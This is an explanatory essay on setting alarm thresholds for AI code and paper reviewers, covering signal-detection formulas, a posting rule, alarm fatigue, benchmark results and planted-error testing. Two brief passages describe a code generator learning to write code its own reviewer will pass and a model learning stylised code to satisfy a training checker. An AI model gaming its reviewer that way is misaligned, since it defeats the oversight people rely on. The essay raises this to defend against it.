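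Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *A*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*))

Here *d*′ is the sensitivity and *c* is the threshold, or criterion. The function *z* converts a rate to a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of faulty changes and 16% of sound ones has a *d*′ of about 2 and a *c* of 0. A *d*′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

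A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model acts too rarely or too often. On a test of whether AI models know when to use a tool, two small models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of the score on cases that need the tool and the score on cases that don't. Gemma rarely used the tool, even where it should have, while Phi used it on most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Gemma therefore needs to use the tool more often and Phi less often.

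In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards.

| Low to medium effort | Extra wrong changes rejected, of 55 | Extra correct changes rejected, of 35 | Balanced accuracy |
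|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | .635 to .735 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 5 | .581 to .582 |

Opus became better at telling wrong changes from correct ones. Haiku, the smallest model, mostly rejected more changes of both kinds, although at high effort it caught seven more wrong changes and rejected three fewer correct ones. The samples are small, and some of the "wrong" changes may be fine. An AI model that Shen and colleagues used to check the labels judged that 32 of the 55 had failed a test for something the original request did not require.

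A reviewer's threshold can also shift for reasons unrelated to the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's criteria. The models could always see the customer review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations also came with an account, in varying detail, of how the assistant had checked them. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two Anthropic models barely changed. A team that starts attaching longer explanations to its work may therefore get more false alarms from the same AI reviewer.

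A team can deliberately shift a model's threshold by telling it how common errors are. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes tests in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, with sensitivity roughly unchanged. In the other 24 it made no difference, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. A team that tells its reviewer that 5% of changes are faulty should check whether this affects what the reviewer flags.

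### When a finding is worth posting

OpenAI uses a rule of this kind for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment's expected benefit to exceed the cost of checking it and the expected damage if it is wrong. Let *P* be the probability that the finding is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage done by a false alarm. The expected value of posting is then

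*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

The reader pays *V* whether or not the finding is right. Posting is worthwhile when the total is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain *P* gives *P* × (*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the reviewer should post when

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to another 30 minutes of work. The threshold for raising an alarm then depends on how much work a caught error saves.

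| Work saved by catching the error | Calculation, in minutes | Post if the finding is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50 / 630 | 8% |
| 2 hours | 50 / 150 | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 50 / 60 | 83% |
| 15 minutes | 50 / 45 | Never |

In the last row, even a reviewer who is certain should stay silent, because checking takes more time than the error would waste. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but trivial comments, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

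By this rule, a question can be worth asking even when the suspected problem is unlikely. If the junior engineer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the new 30-second wait causes double charges, and sorting them out would take ten hours, the question is worth asking because 10% is above the 8% threshold. Good evidence also lowers the threshold by making a finding quicker to check. If the error would take up two hours, a finding that takes a colleague 20 minutes to check needs to be 33% likely to be right, but one that takes three minutes needs to be only 22% likely.

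The rule needs a realistic *P*. If findings that the AI reviewer marks as 80% certain have proved right only 40% of the time, the team should use 40%. *F* is harder to estimate. It includes the harm when an author follows a wrong suggestion and breaks working code, and the harm when readers take later flags less seriously, which could be the largest part.

### One reviewer at two thresholds

Suppose a team reviews 2,000 changes, of which 100 contain an error. Its AI reviewer has a loose and a strict setting. The loose setting has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, while the strict setting has rates of 60% and 3%. Sensitivity is almost identical at the two settings (*d*′ of 2.12 and 2.13), so they differ only in their threshold. Each flag takes 20 minutes to check.

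| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 380 | 57 |
| Flags to check | 470 | 117 |
| Precision | 19% | 51% |
| Hours spent checking | 157 | 39 |
| Net hours saved if a caught error is worth 2 hours | 23 | 81 |
| Net hours saved if a caught error is worth 10 hours | 743 | 561 |

The loose setting catches 30 more errors but takes about 118 more hours of checking, so it is the better choice when catching an error is worth more than about 3.9 hours. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide for this choice, because a reviewer that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of changes, compared with 95.2% for the strict setting and 80.5% for the loose one.

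Average precision can also mislead a team choosing between the settings. Of the loose setting's flags, 19% are right, but the team should look at the 353 flags that only the loose setting raises. Only 30 of those, or 8.5%, are real errors, which is barely above the 8% threshold for a ten-hour error. The loose setting's advantage nearly vanishes once the team also counts 30 minutes for each false alarm, which raises the break-even value from 3.9 hours to 9.3.

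A setting between the two would save more time than either. If the reviewer's suspicions follow the bell curves the formulas assume, flagging everything above 8% would catch about 80 errors with about 185 false alarms. Counting 30 minutes for each false alarm and ten hours for each error, it would save about 620 hours, compared with about 550 for the loose setting and 530 for the strict one.

The figures so far assume that people open every flag. Suppose instead that they open 90% of the strict setting's flags but only half of the loose setting's, because four in five of those are wrong. At ten hours an error, the strict setting now saves 505 hours and the loose one 372. These totals leave out the 30-minute charge because it mostly stood for readers' lost attention, which the skipped flags now reflect. The loose setting saves more only if people open at least 68% of its flags. The calculation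 also assumes that readers skip right and wrong flags equally often. If they can spot the promising ones, skipping reduces the loose setting's savings by less.

### How false alarms wear down the response

Intensive care units have long used devices that raise alarms too readily. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult units sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, or roughly one every two minutes. Earlier studies found that more than 80% of alarms need no action. Staff exposed to so many alarms can become slow to respond or stop responding, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

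Nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described this happening to them. One compared it to building up a tolerance. The same nurse recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The staff resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

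In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured how much extra alarms reduce the response, which interviews can't show. They examined about 1.3 million on-screen reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, two more reminders per visit would roughly halve acceptance (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), about as large a fall as the worked example assumes. Each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

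It is less clear that people tire of alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of six new reminders did not fall steadily in the months after launch, and that clinicians with more patients accepted as many reminders as others. They compared clinicians with one another, so differences between the clinicians' patients may explain part of the result. They also cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. But in another study they cite, the response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

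The evidence against false alarms is stronger. Ancker and colleagues describe it as well established in research on how people work with machines that false alarms make people less responsive. False alarms may also make people worse at the task being interrupted. Ancker and colleagues treat repeated reminders as close to false alarms, since a clinician who has already dealt with a reminder learns little from seeing it again. An AI code reviewer that reruns on every new version of a change could easily repeat findings in the same way, so it should keep a record of those the author has already refuted.

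A lack of complaints doesn't show that a threshold is right. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a participant who felt no fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts. Software teams may be just as quiet. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found 15,652 unresolved AI review comments in open-source projects, of which only 1,056 (7%) had received a reply. In the discussions the researchers read, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code's author had made the choice deliberately. For the other 93%, nobody can tell whether the code's author disagreed or never read the comment. Requiring one of the three answers described earlier (accept, refute or defer) would let a team calculate how responses change with the number of flags.

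### Why OpenAI's reviewer favours precision

Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that safeguards often fail because people find them slow, noisy or cumbersome and work around them. Their reviewer checked every proposed change inside OpenAI and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) explains that GPT-5 finds many real issues along with many false ones when asked for every possible issue, but makes fewer mistakes and misses more when asked only for serious bugs. Users can adjust this threshold by writing instructions for a project.

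OpenAI also improved the reviewer's sensitivity. With access to the whole code base and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, whereas moving the threshold can improve only one of the two.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for changes written by Codex and 53% for changes written by people. These figures are a year old and describe earlier models. They also measure precision only roughly, because authors can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. The 20 minutes allowed above for a check is too short for such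 comments, and a reader who gives up at that point will record a correct comment as a false alarm.

#### A checker for training has the opposite priorities

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score a model's attempts while training it to write code. For this use, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible over avoiding false alarms. This fits the posting rule because a program reads the result, so checking takes almost no time and no reader loses patience. If *V* is zero and a false alarm does only one minute's worth of damage, the bar for a two-hour error falls from 33% to under 1%.

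False alarms in training still do some harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a checker may learn to write overcautious or stylised code. They therefore treat the reviewer that people see as a separate training task, and a team should be equally wary of using one checker both to train models and to review work for people.

#### Other code reviewers

Commercial tools differ in how they balance catching more problems against bothering people less. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI reviewers on public software projects and counted a comment as useful if the developer acted on it.

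| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank of 11 when precision counts more | Rank of 11 when recall counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Codex | 67% | 34% | 5 | 9 |
| CodeRabbit | 55% | 50% | 8 | 1 |

A team that knows how harmful its errors are can therefore choose a different tool from the one at the top of a general ranking. The benchmark probably overstates recall throughout, because it counts only issues that developers went on to fix and leaves out those that everyone missed. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two others work for companies whose tools it ranks.

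Other tests give much lower figures, though these are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who define a correct comment differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports 25% to 38% precision and 12% to 20% recall for the review tool of that name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached 23% to 29% recall with two older models, but only 7% to 8% precision. At that precision, the average comment barely meets the threshold for a ten-hour error, and the least certain ones must fall below it. OpenCodeReview filters comments before posting them, discarding only those that the code change directly contradicts. This removes false alarms while losing few real findings, so it is more like a gain in sensitivity than a stricter threshold.

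#### What developers complain about

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said the company's first review bots were "super noisy", so people would ignore them. In the survey, 11% had scaled back AI review because of complaints or had seen others do so. The table shows how many respondents encountered each problem at least half the time.

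| Problem with AI review | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It missed important issues | 54% |
| Authors did not engage with its comments | 45% |
| It nitpicked | 42% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Its comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

The most common complaint was about missed errors. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce nitpicking but increase misses, so a team with both problems needs a reviewer that is better at telling real errors from trivial issues. Developers found it very useful to run several passes or several AI agents on one change, though the survey did not measure whether this caught more errors.

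A strict threshold also makes a clean review less informative. In the worked example, the strict setting passes 1,883 changes, of which 40 are faulty, so a clean review lowers the chance that a change contains an error only from 5% to 2.1%. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the survey, 46% of developers often worried that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI. A page that reports "no comments" could also state how many errors the reviewer usually misses.

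### Different thresholds for different risks

A team doesn't have to use one threshold for everything. Meta sorts code changes by risk before deciding who reviews them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, called RADAR, which works roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude some changes whatever their apparent risk, including changes to open-source code and to code covered by financial reporting law.
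2. A model estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service.
3. The change goes on only if its risk is low enough for its source. For changes that people wrote, the default limit is the safest 5%. For AI-written changes, it is the safest 20%, or 50% if the source has a good safety record.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
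5. Approved AI-written changes wait for a set time before they go live, so that a person can still reject them.

The risk model is tuned for recall. In Adams and colleagues' example, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes contain the remaining 40%, so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Flagging this loosely does little harm, because a flag only sends the change to ordinary human review and doesn't interrupt anyone with a claim that something is wrong.

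RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Developers reversed the released changes a third as often as others, and the released changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so these rates would probably be low even if its AI reviewer contributed nothing. When Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no sign of more harm. They acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

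A smaller team can do much the same by estimating *S* for each kind of work. A wording change on a help page might take 15 minutes to fix, so an AI reviewer should not flag it. A display fault might take two hours, and a payment fault ten. The reviewer then needs instructions for each part of the code base.

### When precision-first is the wrong choice

Favouring precision makes sense when errors are fairly common, quick to repair and easy to reverse. It is a poor policy for an error that is rare, grave and irreversible, such as a change that deletes customers' payment records along with the backups. If such an error would result in 1,000 lost hours, the posting rule's threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

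Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 changes contain an error like this, and the reviewer runs at the loose setting from the worked example. It catches nine and raises 1,998 false alarms. Checking them, plus a 30-minute penalty for each false alarm, takes about 1,670 hours, and the nine catches save 9,000. That saving depends on people reading the flags carefully, and a person who finds one real error in 223 flags is unlikely to keep doing so. The silenced blood pressure alarm in intensive care shows that a low threshold gives little protection once people stop responding.

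Raising the threshold would let more of these errors through. Keeping the loose setting and applying it to fewer changes is better. If only 200 of the 10,000 changes can delete stored records, and all ten errors are among them, the same reviewer still catches nine but raises only 38 false alarms. About one flag in five is then right, because the base rate of errors among the changes it reads has risen from 0.1% to 5%. A program can reduce the burden further by running each flagged change on a copy of the database and counting the records afterwards. The deletion can stay on hold until someone has cleared the flag, while the rest of the release goes ahead.

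For the worst errors, converting harm into hours can be misleading. No number of saved minutes makes up for a patient's death, and a company that a single error could close can't rely on doing well on average. A team can instead set a minimum hit rate for such errors, and only then look for ways to reduce false alarms. Real cases will be too rare to measure the hit rate, so the team has to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

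The estimates in the posting rule are also less reliable when the author may be trying to get an error past the reviewer. Trębacz raises this risk for AI-written code because OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are part of the same model, and the generator might learn to write code that the reviewer passes. An author who can predict which faults the reviewer will find too doubtful to mention can get those faults past a strict threshold. A team worried about deliberate sabotage should therefore run a separate check with a lower threshold and send its flags to people whose job is to investigate them.

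## Measuring error-catching with planted errors

A team needs to know its hit rate to choose a sensible alarm threshold, but it can't learn that rate from ordinary work, because nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. A planted error is one that someone puts into the material on purpose to see whether reviewers find it. The share they find is their hit rate for errors of that kind. Control items, which the organiser leaves untouched, give the false alarm rate.

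### Running the test

For the software team, a test might run as follows.

1. *Choose the material.* The organiser picks past changes that resemble the team's usual work, that the reviewers have not seen, and that have run for months without trouble.
2. *Plant the errors.* Someone who knows the code puts one error into each of some of the changes, and records its place, why it is wrong and what a reviewer must say to have found it. The errors cover the kinds the team worries about, such as a wrong value, two calculations that no longer agree, or a deleted safety check. A few show only when two members combine what they know.
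3. *Check the errors.* A second expert confirms that each one would do harm.
4. *Keep control items.* The organiser leaves the other changes alone and shuffles everything together.
5. *Run three arrangements.* The AI reviews every change alone. Half of the people review the first half of the changes alone and the second half with the AI, and the other people do the opposite, so nobody sees a change twice.
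6. *Judge every flag.* Experts who don't know who raised a flag decide whether it names the planted error, a real error that nobody planted, something trivial, or no error at all.

Checking the planted errors matters because an alteration is not always an error. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had AI models alter one methodological detail in descriptions of machine learning experiments, then asked people with graduate training to check a sample. They estimate that 86% of the alterations were real flaws. The share was only 66% among alterations that three leading models had all missed. For most of the alterations they rejected, the checkers agreed that the design had changed but not that it was clearly worse. If 14% of a team's planted errors were harmless, even a perfect reviewer would seem to miss 14% of the planted errors.

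The table gives invented results for 400 changes, of which 240 contain a planted error and 160 are controls. A person takes 30 minutes to review a change alone and 36 minutes with the AI, and every flag takes someone another 10 minutes to check.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, of 240 | 120 (50%) | 156 (65%) | 180 (75%) |
| Controls with a false alarm, of 160 | 8 (5%) | 40 (25%) | 16 (10%) |
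| Flags raised | 150 | 360 | 260 |
| Flags that experts judged right | 132 | 188 | 212 |
| Precision | 88% | 52% | 82% |
| Hours of people's time | 225 | 60 | 283 |
| Time per true catch | 102 minutes | 19 minutes | 80 minutes |

The AI alone took less time per true catch than the team. The team found 24 more errors but took about 223 more hours, or more than nine hours for each extra error. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, as in the earlier comparison of loose and strict thresholds.

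A good report also counts the errors that only one member found. Suppose that, working separately, the person and the AI both caught 90 of the planted errors, only the person caught another 30, and only the AI caught another 66, for a total of 186. If they found 180 when working together, the team missed at least six errors that one or both members had found separately. The three-run diagnosis described earlier can help show how those errors were lost.

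Precision measured in a test does not carry over to ordinary work, because planting errors raises the base rate. Here 60% of the changes contain a planted error, whereas 5% of the changes in the team's normal work contain an error. At that 5% rate, the same hit and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 28% for the team and 12% for the AI alone, counting at most one flag per change.

### How many errors to plant

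The team in the example caught 10 percentage points more of the planted errors than the AI did. To judge whether that gap could be luck, the organiser can look at just the errors that only one of them caught. Suppose the team caught 48 errors that the AI missed, and the AI caught 24 that the team missed. If the two were equally good, each of these 72 errors would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 48 to 24 would come up less than 1% of the time. This is called McNemar's test. The next table applies it to the same 10-point gap in smaller tests.

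| Planted errors | Only the team caught | Only the AI caught | Chance of so uneven a split if they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 24% |
| 120 | 24 | 12 | 7% |
| 180 | 36 | 18 | 2% |
| 240 | 48 | 24 | Under 1% |

A measured 10-point gap becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level with about 140 errors. Someone planning a test should plant more, because the measured gap will vary around the true one. A true 10-point gap would reach significance only a little over half the time with 140 errors, and about four times in five with 240. If each arrangement reviewed different errors instead of the same ones, the test would need about 330 for each to have that four-in-five chance.

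These figures assume that the two arrangements disagree on 30% of the errors. If they disagree on fewer, a smaller test will do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers on planted errors in research papers and reports results close to the borderline. A gain of 10.4 points on 173 errors had a 0.5% chance of arising by luck, which implies the two reviewers disagreed on only about a fifth of the errors. A gain of 8.3 points on 144 errors had a 5.8% chance.

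Putting many errors into one document weakens a test, because a reviewer who is tired or doesn't know the subject will miss several at once. If results within a document correlate at just 0.1, ten errors in one document provide only about as much information as five in separate documents. The test also needs many controls. With 160, a measured false alarm rate of 10% could easily reflect a true rate of 5% or 15%.

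For the grave and rare errors in the previous section, the team wants to establish a minimum hit rate, not compare hit rates. If reviewers catch all of 59 planted errors of one kind, the team can be 95% confident that their hit rate for that kind is above 95%, since a reviewer with a 95% hit rate would catch all 59 less than one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049). To show a rate above 99% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to catch all of 299 planted errors.

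### What early tests found

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used planted errors to test CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code. They paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into each of a set of programs written by ChatGPT and describe it as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also ran an AI critic three times on each edited program and tried to use only bugs that it missed at least once. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then looked for the bugs. They typically took about 50 minutes per program, so 240 programs would take one person about 200 hours.

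Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, their critiques were about as complete as the AI's alone and had fewer invented problems and nitpicks. Compared with the critiques of contractors working unaided, these critiques were more complete but had more invented problems and nitpicks.

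*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on natural errors rather than planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted, mostly by publishing a correction and otherwise by retracting the paper. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched one of these errors, and Son and colleagues counted the rest as false.

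AI reviewers have since become much better at finding errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches on the 29 SPOT errors that concern equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool found 26 (89.7%) with the same model. It divides a paper into parts, has the model study each part at length, and then merges the reports. Even with only 29 errors, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

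These results are not comparable with the original 21.1%, which covers all kinds of errors, including duplicated images. In four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, though they checked each of its decisions themselves.

They did not count false alarms in that test. The nearest evidence comes from two computer science conferences, where authors could try an earlier version of the tool before submitting their papers. Its comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact according to 55.8% of the 124 survey respondents at one conference and 64.8% of the 733 at the other. More than 90% in each group still called the feedback helpful, so authors will apparently tolerate many wrong comments on their own work when some are valuable. They may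 tolerate fewer when reviewing other people's work.

### One hundred errors in ten papers

Working with Claude, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including faulty statistics and unjustified causal claims. Litvak then gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

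Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to find, Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One paper lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, and another lost a statistical step that its method requires.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. One paper, for example, no longer stated that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

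Omissions are probably hard to catch because nothing on the page is wrong, so a reviewer has to know what ought to be there. Litvak cites a benchmark in which models struggled to identify what someone had removed from a document even when they could see both versions. Some of the seven may also be weak errors, since Litvak spot-checked the set without verifying every item, and *Tampered ML* found the most doubtful flaws among those that every top model missed. A reviewer with a checklist of required content might do better, though Litvak did not test one.

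Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows whether the systems' other findings were right. GPT-5.5 raised 512 findings to catch 71 planted errors. Its precision could be anywhere from about 14%, if all the other findings were wrong, to 100%, if they were all right. Systems that caught more errors generally also raised more findings, and without false-alarm rates the test can't show whether they were better at detecting errors or just had a looser threshold for reporting them.

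The missing figure also affects the costs. Litvak reports the price of running each system, and the last column below adds the time a person would need to check every finding, at 20 minutes each.

| System | Errors caught | Findings | Price per error caught | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.04 | 2.4 hours |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | $8.77 | 1.8 hours |
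| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.08 | 1.5 hours |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription | 1.4 hours |

Refine.ink costs about 200 times as much as GPT-5.5 per error caught, but it could still be cheaper overall because it would save someone about 37 minutes of checking per error. Small gaps between systems mean little with only 100 errors. GPT-5.4 caught 60 without extra reasoning and 56 with it, a difference too small to show whether the reasoning hurt.

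### Judging every flag

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a GPT-5 checker and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers to find objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes and a second removed those it classed as false alarms. The researchers judged all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure the hit rate, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

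False alarms often came from unusual notation or faulty conversion of the page into text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. A person can spot this quickly by looking at the original page. The 83.2% may be somewhat high or low for other papers, because the researchers judged their own tool and chose only papers in which it had flagged something potentially serious.

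Their results show why experts need to check control items. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and 4.66 on average. At 83.2% precision, that is nearly four real mistakes per paper. If the SPOT papers were similar, a perfect reviewer would have listed about five mistakes in each. SPOT's list has only 1.1 per paper, so about four of the five would have counted as false alarms, and the reviewer's measured precision could not have exceeded about 22%. Son and colleagues thought unlisted errors highly unlikely, so this may not explain much of o3's 6.1% precision, but it would lower the measured precision of stronger reviewers more. A planted-error test will likewise penalise reviewers for finding existing errors if the organiser counts every flag on an untouched item as false.

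Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected much more expert judgment. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. Each model could read the papers' code and data files and raise at most five points per paper.

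| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated person on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 81.8% of those were correct. A test that treated human reviews as the complete list of errors would have counted all of that 26% as false alarms.

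In 37 comments, which bear on Litvak's finding about omissions, the scientists complained that an AI had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air quality for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes a procedure for correcting it. Telling an AI to look for omissions may therefore make it catch more deletions but also report more omissions that don't exist. To measure both effects, an organiser needs items with the required passage deleted and control items that still contain it, preferably in an unexpected place.

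Kim and colleagues planted no errors, so their study does not measure how many errors no reviewer caught. When two scientists in the study rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. A team should report those two judgments separately.

### When people don't judge the flags

The other two studies did not have experts judge each flag. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026), a single-author study, compared AI comments on 20 computer architecture submissions from Wu's own career with the human reviews written at the time. Ten AI reviewers together matched 85% of the human comments on an average paper, and 139 of the 145 comments that the human reviewers had treated as major. Wu counts an AI comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made it, so some false alarms may be real problems that the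 reviewers overlooked.

Biswas and colleagues ran a much larger trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. An AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 submissions, alongside the human reviews. Separately, they planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A model given a single request found 43% of them, and the full system, which examined each paper in several stages, found 64%.

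In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. These ratings suggest that the AI reviews raised more false alarms, but they don't provide a false alarm rate because the survey collected opinions instead of checking each criticism. The people who chose to answer may also not be typical.

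| Study | Hit rate on planted errors | Who judged the flags | Share of AI flags judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 30% to 71% of 100 | Nobody | Unknown |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% of 90 | The researchers | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | None planted | 45 scientists | 82% to 86% |
| Wu | None planted | Nobody, but an AI compared them with human reviews | About 69% matched a human comment |
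| Biswas and colleagues | 64% of 783 | Nobody | Unknown |

In the conference trial, the system's final review also left out some of the errors it had found. The stage that checked whether a paper's contribution was significant found 82 of the 154 planted errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 69. People also seem to have left some of the system's findings unused. Only 13.8% of the human reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, though 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch. A team should therefore score its final decision as well as the errors it flags.

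### When an AI does the grading

In Litvak's test and the conference trial, an AI model decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error. This saves a lot of time, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the reviewer. Suppose the planted error is a 30-second wait, which is shorter than the bank's 60-second limit, and the AI reviewer comments only that users can't adjust the wait. An AI grader that also missed the bank's limit might count this as a catch. A grader that judges whether flags are correct could likewise approve an invented problem because it would have made the same mistake.

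Wu's study is exposed to this because Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments and matched them to the human ones. The matching was also generous, since the model rated similarity from 0 to 1 and any rating of 0.35 or higher counted as a catch. Litvak reports that the first grading methods the AI proposed were too simple, and checked only a few of the final grades by hand.

An organiser can measure a grader's mistakes and correct for them. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 decide whether two criticisms made the same point, and compared it with people on 164 pairs. It recognised 87.1% of the true matches (its sensitivity, here meaning the grader's own hit rate) and 96.8% of the non-matches (its specificity). They then applied a standard correction:

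true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

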